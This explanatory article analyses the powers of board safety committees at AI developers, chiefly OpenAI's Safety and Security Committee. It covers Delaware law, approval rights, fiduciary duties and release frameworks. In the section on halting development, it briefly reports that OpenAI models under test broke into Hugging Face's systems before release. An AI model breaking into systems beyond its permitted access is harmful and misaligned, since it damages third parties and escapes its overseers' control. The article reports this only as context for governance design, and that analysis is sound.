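# Board safety committees at AI developers: powers, duty to the mission, and survival through restructuring

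## What a board safety committee is and which AI developers have one

A board safety committee is a small group of company directors whom the full board has made responsible for safety. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the committee mainly reviews new models. Its members hear the results of the company's tests and ask for more evidence where the testing looks thin. The most powerful committees can also hold a model back from release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the best-documented example. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive. By that September, it had become a committee of outside directors with authority to delay a release.

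The argument for such a committee is that the managers who decide whether a model is ready are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and people without those responsibilities may judge the risk more soberly. Whether a committee can do so in practice depends on company law, especially on who granted its power and who can revoke it.

### What a board does and how it delegates

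A board of directors oversees a company's management, which runs the business from day to day. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and are legally accountable for their oversight. Most directors of a large company have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year, and learn about the company largely from its managers.

A full board cannot follow everything closely, so it gives some of its work to committees, such as the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Delaware, the US state whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), lets a board delegate many of its powers to a committee of directors, though not all. A committee cannot change the company's bylaws, for example. The board defines the committee's powers in a resolution or charter, which may let the committee decide matters in the board's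 place or only make recommendations that the full board can reject.

According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI over the company's restructuring, the SSC's powers come from a "unanimous written consent" of 15 September 2024. This is a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting.

A board can usually replace its safety committee's members, narrow the committee's task or dissolve it. So the committee has about as much power as the board allows, unless someone outside the board has restricted what the board can do. OpenAI has accepted one modest restriction of this kind: its nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

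### Groups that resemble a board committee

AI developers have other bodies that deal with safety. Press reports sometimes confuse them with board safety committees, but the bodies differ in what they can make a company do. When Fortune (2024) covered the founding of the SSC, it described two researchers who had left OpenAI earlier that month as members of "the safety committee", which did not yet exist when they left.

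A management safety group consists of employees. OpenAI has one, the Safety Advisory Group, which works under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the policy has this group determine which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its members see the test results first and understand them better than most directors could, but they work for the chief executive, whose launch they may have to oppose. Members of a board committee know much less, but they do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

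An outside advisory council consists of experts who neither work for the company nor sit on its board. They give opinions but have no vote, and the company breaks no rule by ignoring them. Unless a contract provides otherwise, they see only what the company chooses to show them. When OpenAI founded the SSC, it took on individual advisers in this role, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Such advisers can be very useful to a committee, since few directors know much about securing a data centre.

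Anthropic has a different arrangement again. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees do not rule on particular models. If they thought a release reckless, they could replace the directors who allowed it, but that would be a drastic and probably slow remedy. Their appointees also make up a majority only if the trustees fill the seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors in early October, but one of its four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

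Someone judging an unfamiliar body will therefore learn more from who can dismiss its members, and what should happen under the formal rules if they say no, than from its name.

### Fiduciary duty, public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

Directors must use their powers in line with their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company or purpose they serve. Care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty requires them to keep their own interests and those of outsiders from influencing the decision.

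Suppose a director believes that a new model could help somebody build a weapon, and that three more months of work would fix the problem but lose the company a large contract. On an ordinary company's board, the director has to argue for delay mostly in terms of the company's long-term value, such as the lawsuits it might face or the customers it might lose. Harm to strangers is hard to include in that argument if it will never cost the company anything.

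A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' interests, so the director in the example could speak more openly about the strangers at a PBC. Anthropic is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists what its directors have to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

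But a duty to balance does not determine what a PBC board must decide. In its explanation of the trust, Anthropic says the PBC form gives the board "legal latitude", which seems right. Given the same facts, one board could hold a model back for the public's sake and another could release it, and both would be equally safe from a lawsuit. Because OpenAI's business is also a PBC, its charter has a stricter rule for safety and security issues, under which directors consider only the mission.

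OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a PBC named OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit parent, which the legal documents call the "NFP", took the name OpenAI Foundation. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders, its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose and to the public it is meant to benefit.

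Humanity cannot go to court on its own behalf. Under Delaware law, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. This is why the attorneys general of Delaware and California had so much to say about the company's structure, and why many of the SSC's powers appear in agreements with them.

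The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit parent's board, but the subsidiary owns the models and employs nearly all the people who build them. A committee of one legal entity has no automatic right to give orders to another entity's staff, so the SSC also relies on a contract between the two entities that gives it the right to approve the subsidiary's actions on safety and security.

The two boards have mostly the same members, which adds a further complication. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described them in October 2025 as virtually identical, except that the SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. A dual director, who sits on both, owes a duty to the mission on one board and a somewhat different duty on the other, though both boards may discuss the same model.

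### Share classes and change of control

In the simplest company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits. Founders and investors often separate the votes from the money by creating classes of shares with different rights. At OpenAI, for example, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the PBC's equity when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held roughly 27%. But the Foundation appoints every member of the PBC's board and can remove them, because it alone holds the Class N stock that carries this power.

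Share-class letters have no standard meaning across companies. Anthropic also has Class N stock, but its version is non-voting and held mainly by strategic business partners. Anthropic's Class T stock, which belongs to the trust, carries the power to elect most of the company's directors. Before its public offering, Anthropic plans to issue a single Class F share to a company of its co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits.

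Shareholders elect directors and directors choose committees, so a safety committee depends on the company's share structure. A change of control is a sale, merger, share issue or other event that moves the power to choose directors from one holder to another. A buyer that leaves the committee's charter unchanged can still appoint a new board, which can fill the committee with people less inclined to object. Anyone setting up a committee therefore has to consider the shares as well as the charter. The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI's public benefit corporation.

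### How OpenAI's committee began

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, is the only director involved who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, and the board's inability to sustain that decision gave reason to question how effective its oversight of the company was.

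Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike accused the company of neglecting its safety culture in favour of "shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with its leadership over priorities.

OpenAI (2024) announced the new committee on 28 May and said in the same notice that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, meaning one intended to be among the most capable in the world. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired both it and the full board, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes, after which it would make recommendations to the full board,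 but it could not make decisions itself.

The committee was a weak check on management. Altman would help review processes he was responsible for, the employees on the committee would assess their own departments, and the full board could reject anything the committee proposed. Fortune remarked at the time that Altman's role might attract scrutiny, given what Leike had just said. But the mixed membership suited a quick internal review rather well, because it included the people who knew the systems, and a committee that only makes recommendations needs less independence than one that makes decisions.

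The committee's membership changed before the review ended. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June, when he became a director. In August, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter to the board and the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works on the safety and robustness of AI models, so the committee now had a director who could understand a technical evaluation without help.

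OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company adopted recommendations in five areas, the first of which was to make the committee itself independent. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other named members. Altman, the chief executive, had served on the committee that made the recommendations but was no longer a member. The announcement also did not list Taylor or the five employees.

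"Independent" here means independent of management. None of the four worked for OpenAI, but they still belonged to a board on which Altman sat.

The committee's task changed along with its membership. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve the safety framework that set the criteria for launches. Before the announcement, it had looked at the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI had just released in preview. Fortune (2024) described the change as a move from making recommendations to having authority to delay launches.

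OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This wording left unclear whether the committee held that power alone or shared it with the board and could not use it against the board's wishes. By February 2025, in a progress report on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) had dropped the mention of the full board and attributed the power to delay to the committee alone. The 2025 memorandum with California uses stronger wording and refers to halting a release.

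Kolter still chairs the committee. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, to the OpenAI board. In his announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as overseeing risk management at the company.

### The developers compared

The table lists each developer's highest body with documented responsibility for AI safety and whether any document allows that body to stop a release. "Not established" means the question is open, so the company may still have such a committee.

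| Developer | Highest body with a safety role | At board level? | Documented power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Yes, on the board of the nonprofit parent | Yes, in the 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | Board of directors, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust electing a majority of its seats | The board, yes; the trust stands outside it | The board has general authority over the company; the trust's published powers cover elections, briefings and outside review |
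| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic is the harder of the two documented cases to classify. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, judges that its trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That is largely right about the trust's main power, which is to choose directors, but it may understate the changes Anthropic made in April 2026. The company authorised the trust to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and it made regular briefings of the trust a formal requirement. These are useful safety functions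 because a trustee who can call in a reviewer depends less on what managers volunteer, but they don't allow the trust to stop a release.

The two sets of powers also have different sources. The right to elect directors attaches to the trust's Class T stock. The right to request a review comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes itself as voluntary. The company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in an earlier version to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Such a promise binds the company only while it remains in the policy, and it does not give a named group of people the authority to order a pause.

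It is also unclear whether Anthropic's board has its own safety committee in addition to the trust. A company's prospectus normally describes board committees in its management section, so that is the place to check. For publicly traded companies, the equivalent sources are the committee charters and the proxy statement, which stockholders receive before each annual vote.

The important word in such charters is the verb. Many boards ask an audit or risk committee to "review" or "oversee" a long list of dangers, which may well include AI. That committee can question managers and report to the board, but it cannot hold back a model unless another document gives it the power. If the company's safety framework leaves the release decision to executives, then the highest body below the full board that can stop a launch is a management one, whatever the board committee is called.

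## Defining what the committee can review, delay and stop

A board safety committee's power depends on which decisions managers must bring to it, and when. It also depends on whether managers may go ahead if the committee doesn't answer, who can overrule it, and what happens if managers bypass it.

Most public information about what OpenAI's SSC can review, delay and stop comes from two paragraphs of the October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General. Paragraph 9 covers oversight and the approval right, which is the committee's contractual say over the PBC's actions. Paragraph 11 covers safety measures the committee can demand, including halting a release.

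Both paragraphs depend on things OpenAI has not published: the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, the contract containing the approval right, and any explanation of what the company takes "safety and security" to cover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called for the consent's release as soon as the restructuring closed. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking for the consent, and also for the wording of the contract. By then OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in place. California's attorney general should know more than the public, because OpenAI must promptly provide the contract and any material amendments.

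### The five questions, applied to OpenAI

Paragraph 9 carries over the powers in the 2024 consent and quotes one of them, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. This power covers model development and deployment. The paragraph also requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security "as described above".

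Unlike oversight, a right to approve actions requires someone to ask the committee before acting. The right seems to cover development as well, because the words "as described above" tie it to the oversight clause. But the same sentence requires the right to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and outsiders know little about it. If managers had only ever brought launches to the committee, the PBC could argue that the contract preserves only a right to approve launches.

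The memorandum also has no proper definition of "safety and security". Paragraph 8, which contains the mission-only duty, comes closest. Under it, safety and security issues include all the actions and decisions of SSC members in that role, and Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement treats this as the definition. Because this is circular, it doesn't help a manager decide what to bring to the committee, though it may help a court decide which duty applied to something the committee did.

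A new charter should list the events that require a referral to the committee, such as a new model above a stated level of capability, the removal of a safeguard, or a serious security incident. It should also let the committee review any other decision it chooses. Otherwise, the managers the committee is supposed to check will decide what counts as a safety matter.

Paragraph 11 is more definite about the stage at which the committee can step in. The SSC can require mitigation measures, the strongest of which is "halting the release of models or AI systems". The paragraph's wording expressly allows it to halt only releases. So the committee can review how OpenAI develops a model, but no published term clearly lets it stop the development. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the commitments it obtained likewise includes development in the oversight power but only releases in the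 power to halt.

This gap matters because models can do harm before customers have them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, before any release. A smaller gap concerns models already on sale, since "halting the release" does not obviously cover withdrawing them. The committee could call withdrawal a mitigation measure, and might well be right, but a drafter can avoid the argument by writing "delay, restrict, halt or withdraw".

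The memorandum has no rule for what happens if the SSC doesn't respond, and the committee's two powers imply different answers. If the PBC needs approval, it has to wait for the committee to agree, but if the committee only has the power to halt, a launch goes ahead until the committee objects. The word "effective" adds to the doubt because it could describe a right that works in practice or an informal arrangement that amounts to approval.

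The procedure OpenAI had published before the restructuring supports the weaker reading. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a launch. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, but the procedure does not require a launch to wait for the committee. However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that requests for more data before "final review" had delayed models, which suggests that the committee does examine major models before release.

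A new committee should insist that its silence counts as refusal. Its members will be part-time directors, and if they have to object to stop a launch, they will sometimes do so too late, particularly when launch dates move. This rule could hold up a harmless product if the committee fails to meet. A short deadline for routine decisions would deal with this, provided that a missed deadline sends the question to the full board and does not count as consent.

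No public term lets the chief executive or the PBC's board overrule the SSC. It is less clear whether the Foundation's full board can. Whether a halt is final probably depends on the unpublished consent. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee reviews management's decisions and the full board can reverse them. The memorandum, however, gives the power to halt to the SSC itself. It should prevail over the Framework, which is a company policy, because it is the later document and an agreement with a state official.

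Even so, the full board might be able to lift a particular halt. OpenAI must notify California of material changes to the committee's authority, but directors who lifted one halt could argue that they had not changed that authority. A well-drafted charter would specify whether the full board can reverse the committee's decisions, by what majority, and whether it must record its reasons.

Neither paragraph attaches a consequence to bypassing the committee. If the PBC released a model without asking the committee, the Foundation could sue its own subsidiary for breach of contract or replace the PBC's directors, which OpenAI says it can do at any time. Either remedy would require action by the Foundation's board, and almost all of its members also sit on the PBC's board. The attorney general could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum, but that agreement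 is with the nonprofit, so a claim against the PBC would be less direct.

A practical barrier might help more than any of these lawsuits. For example, the company could set up its release system so that engineers cannot publish a major model until the committee's approval is on record.

### Three decisions tested against the wording

The SSC can clearly halt the public release of a model or an "AI system", a term that should also cover a new product built on an existing model. It can do so even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow its release, so managers cannot defeat an objection by pointing out that the model passed its tests.

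The main uncertainty is what counts as a release. Opening a model to the public plainly does, and giving a few hundred outside testers early access probably does. Company-wide use by OpenAI's own staff is harder to call a release, though a capable model with access to internal systems could do a lot of damage.

**Restarting a paused training run.** OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Not For Private Gain says the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's account of the pause does not attribute any decision to the SSC, so it is unclear whether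 anyone asked for the committee's approval.

It is debatable whether the PBC needed that approval. One can argue that it did because the oversight clause covers development, the approval right refers back to that clause, and "mitigation measures" are not limited to any stage. Requiring a run to stay on hold until its test environment is secure is a mitigation measure in any ordinary sense.

One argument that the committee's powers don't cover individual training runs is that the drafters named releases in both the power to halt and the passage on thresholds, and could easily have added training. The oversight clause also refers to "processes and practices", which may mean the company's general rules for training, not each run. The approval right preserves earlier practice, which, as far as the public record shows, concerned launches.

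The committee's position is probably stronger if it demands conditions than if it forbids a training run outright. Managers would find it hard to deny, for example, that isolating a model from the internet is a mitigation measure. The committee also has some indirect leverage over managers because it can threaten to halt the release of any model trained without the safeguards it requested. But that threat is of little use if the danger comes from the training itself or the company intends to keep the model for its own research.

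OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. No committee of outside directors can work at this speed, so reserving the power to pause training for the committee would be a mistake. It makes more sense to let staff stop a run at any time and to require the committee's consent before a run restarts after a serious incident.

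OpenAI may be creating a suitable document for such a decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its ideal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A committee could approve or reject a safety case much more easily than judge a training run from scratch, but somebody would have to give it that role.

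If the PBC agreed to supply models to a defence ministry, the SSC would have no express power to veto the contract, because neither paragraph mentions contracts or customers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

The committee may still have power over what the company does under the contract. If OpenAI builds a special version of a model for the military, handing it over looks like a model release, which the committee can halt. If OpenAI supplies an existing model but loosens some of its safeguards, the committee's power is arguable. This would be a deployment, and the change would affect safety, but OpenAI could argue that the model had already been released.

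The committee can rely partly on the Preparedness Framework, which applies to a significant change in a model's deployment conditions if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. But the framework covers only certain severe harms. An objection that the customer would use the model to choose targets, or to watch its own citizens, may fall outside the framework and perhaps outside "safety and security" as well. A developer that wants its committee to consider such uses should name them in the charter.

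Once the company has signed a customer contract, halting the deployment may breach it, and directors will feel that pressure even if their duty is to ignore the money. A committee that can stop a deployment but can't stop the company from signing the contract should at least see the contract beforehand, and the contract should make delivery conditional on the committee's approval.

### The two OpenAI frameworks and California's SB 53

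The committee's power to halt a release regardless of the thresholds makes sense because management drafts and applies the Preparedness Framework, which sets them. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

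When a model is ready for assessment, staff report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a management body. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints the group's members and can decide without their participation.

A model can pass this process and still be dangerous. Its risk may lie outside the three categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. The tests may also underestimate what the model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges in the framework. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, subject to conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change. Without the words about thresholds in paragraph 11, managers could tell the committee in each of these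 cases that it had no grounds to object because the rules had been followed.

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations under European rules and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

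| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
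| Models not yet released | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; some internal deployments covered | Mostly externally deployed models; internal ones in some cases |
| SSC's role | Reviews decisions and can require information; the full board can reverse them | Receives material updates "for oversight" |
| OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 | No | Yes |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. That is a fair description of OpenAI's commitments. The newer framework has no express rule to halt development at the Critical level, and it says OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input, whereas the older Preparedness Framework has firmer, though still conditional, commitments to outside testing. But the newer framework is broader in that it covers manipulation and counts much smaller disasters as severe.

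SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, so it can be penalized for breaching that framework but not the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. However, the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could apply if OpenAI misrepresented how it was managing such a risk.

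This division leaves the SSC with very little to do under the enforceable framework. The committee receives material updates for oversight, but the company's lawyers manage the updating process, and for European purposes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks. For more detail on who decides about deployment, the enforceable framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. It would be hard to argue that this cross-reference makes the whole appendix enforceable, and even if it did, the appendix does not include the power to halt. SB 53 is therefore a poor tool for defending the SSC's authority, which rests on the memorandum and the unpublished contract.

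The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. Version 2 is from April 2025, before the restructuring, and omits the committee's power to require mitigation measures. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but did not do so in time. The company was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

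The posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, include no revision of version 2. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anyone who relies on version 2 should check whether OpenAI has since replaced it. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only formatting changes to the Frontier Governance Framework's web page in September. A material update should come with a published changelog within 30 days.

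The rewrite is a good test of the approval right. A framework for deciding when a model is safe is clearly a safety process, so replacing it should count as an action the SSC has to approve. When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, it gave the committee the right to approve the criteria for launches. Version 2 instead sends amendments through the ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides. If the new version does not mention the SSC's approval, outsiders will have reason to doubt that the right extends much beyond individual launches.

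### Whether a contract can bind a Delaware board

All of this assumes that the approval right is legally valid, which is not obvious. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A contract that requires the PBC's directors to get someone else's permission takes away part of that authority.

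The SSC's power over the PBC has to come from the contract, because the PBC cannot grant that power by making the SSC one of its own committees. Under section 141(c), a board can delegate its powers only to a committee of its own directors, and the SSC's chair must not be a director of the PBC.

Companies had long given important stockholders vetoes by contract, but a 2024 ruling cast doubt on the practice. Before listing its shares in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed to seek its founder's approval for 18 categories of action, which covered nearly everything its board might do. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that these terms violated section 141(a) because they left the directors too little room to use their own judgment. The court also said the bank could have lawfully achieved much the same result through its certificate of incorporation. Delaware's Supreme Court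 reversed the judgment in January 2026, holding that the stockholder had sued too late.

By then the Delaware legislature had already enacted Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the approval of a named person or body. The company must receive something in return, and its board sets the minimum. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's certificate of incorporation, or if Delaware law would not allow it in the certificate. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they agree to such a contract and when they carry it out.

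OpenAI's arrangement seems to fit. The Foundation is a stockholder of the PBC, and the SSC is a body whose approval the contract can require. The veto is much narrower than the one in the Moelis case, since it concerns safety and security and leaves most of the business to the PBC's board. The certificate of incorporation also supports the veto, because it already requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on these issues, so a director who respects a halt is unlikely to be betraying the stockholders. It is hard to be more certain while the contract is unpublished, because it contains the details that could cause trouble, such as what the PBC received in return.

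Even a valid contract may be weak, because the usual remedy for breach is money. Damages would be close to useless here because the PBC would pay them to its own parent after the model had been released. The Foundation would need to get a court order quickly to stop the release. A drafter should therefore have the company agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that the committee can seek an injunction, using its own lawyers at the company's expense.

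The veto would be safer in the certificate of incorporation, where OpenAI already puts the Foundation's other consent rights, such as the right to refuse a change to the PBC's stated mission. The certificate is public, and amending it requires a formal filing. Two boards with nearly the same members can amend a private contract between them at any time, and the public may never learn of it.

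## Setting the duty to the mission and who can enforce it

When a committee can halt a release, its members' fiduciary duty determines which reasons they may act on. Directors of most companies, for example, have to take lost revenue into account, while those of OpenAI's PBC must ignore stockholders' losses when they decide a safety question.

### Three duties

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They can spend heavily on safety if it serves the company's long-term value, and courts will rarely question that decision. They may not knowingly break the law, even when it would be profitable, and they must watch for serious risks to the business.

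A PBC's directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets this rule, and section 362 includes it in the definition of a PBC. Neither section assigns weights, so the board must weigh the mission every time but can decide that stockholders' interests matter more on a given occasion. OpenAI's website therefore slightly overstates the duty when it describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission".

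The mission-only duty comes from a provision in the PBC's certificate, described in paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General. On safety and security issues, the board may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". "Any other interest" includes employees' bonuses and a large customer's deadline, so a director may consider these only if they affect the mission.

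Under paragraph 5, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public beneficiaries, and they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" with loyalty and care. This duty applies to everything they do for the nonprofit, whether or not it concerns safety. Members of the SSC are nonprofit directors, so they would owe a duty to the mission even if the PBC's certificate had no special rule.

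The special rule matters more for the PBC's board. Without it, a dual director could vote for a delay as a member of the SSC and then have to weigh the same delay against the stockholders' losses at a PBC meeting. The rule requires the director to consider only the mission at both meetings. On other matters, such as an acquisition, the two duties still differ. Paragraph 21, which requires annual training for dual directors, blurs this difference by treating the duties of both seats as owed to the mission alone. That is right for their nonprofit seats but only partly right for their PBC seats.

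### Replacing the balancing test in the certificate

By default, directors of a PBC do not owe a duty to the mission alone. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of OpenAI's proposed PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate changed their standard obligations. The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous for-profit company had changed them. The attorneys general then obtained such a change for safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain confirms that the provision is in the PBC's certificate.

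A hostile stockholder might challenge the provision by arguing that no certificate can remove the balancing requirement. Paragraph 8 relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to depart from the normal rule that the board runs the company. But section 365 uses the word "shall" for the balancing requirement, and under section 361 the special rules for PBCs prevail over the general corporation law where the two differ.

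The provision would probably survive. The law doesn't say how much weight directors must give each interest, so a certificate that gives one interest all the weight on one class of decisions arguably fixes in advance a choice the board could have made case by case. Investors also bought their shares when the provision was already in a public document. Still, the duty is more secure in the nonprofit, where nobody disputes that directors must serve the mission. A developer with a nonprofit parent therefore has a good reason to put its safety committee there.

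A drafter should also state what happens when directors breach the duty. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, section 365(c) says that a PBC director who has no conflict of interest and fails to balance properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The section covers only balancing, so a certificate with a mission-only duty should expressly treat a knowing breach of that duty as a breach of loyalty.

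### A four-week delay under each duty

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model, and its safety staff ask for four more weeks to fix a weakness that criminals might exploit. Managers estimate that the delay would cost $500 million. The staff estimate, with little confidence in either number, that the fix would lower the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. A disaster would do $200 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost business.

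On these figures, the delay saves the company an expected $200 million (1% of $20 billion), which is less than the delay costs. It saves the world as a whole an expected $2 billion.

| What the directors might consider | Ordinary company | PBC that balances | Mission-only duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $500 million cost of delay | Must consider | Must weigh | May not consider as a loss to stockholders |
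| The company's own $20 billion loss in a disaster | Must consider | Must weigh | May not consider for stockholders' sake |
| The $180 billion loss to everyone else | May consider if it affects the company's value | Must weigh | Must consider |
| What users lose by waiting four weeks | May consider if it affects the company's value | Must weigh | Must consider if it affects the mission |
| A less careful rival gaining ground | May consider as a commercial threat | May consider as a threat to profits or to the public | May consider only as a threat to the mission |
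| Likely result | Release, though the board could justify a delay | Either | Delay, unless waiting would do the mission more harm |

The ordinary company's directors have more discretion than the arithmetic suggests. They could reasonably believe that a disaster would destroy the company, or that a reputation for caution attracts customers, and a court would hardly ever overrule them. But they need some such belief, because they would be exposed to a claim if they openly decided to sacrifice $500 million of stockholders' money purely to protect strangers.

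Directors of the balancing PBC could delay the model's release for the strangers' sake and give that as their reason. They could also release it on schedule, provided they had informed themselves about the weakness and had no personal conflict of interest.

The difference is sharpest if the staff have overestimated the fix. If it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving to the world falls to $200 million, and a PBC board that weighs the interests dollar for dollar would release the model. The mission-only duty excludes the $500 million from the comparison, so even this small reduction favours delay.

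Directors whose only duty is to the mission can still have a reason to release a model. If it would help doctors or defend computer networks, waiting deprives people of those benefits, and the directors have to consider that loss. Otherwise they could keep postponing the release, since another month of testing nearly always removes some risk.

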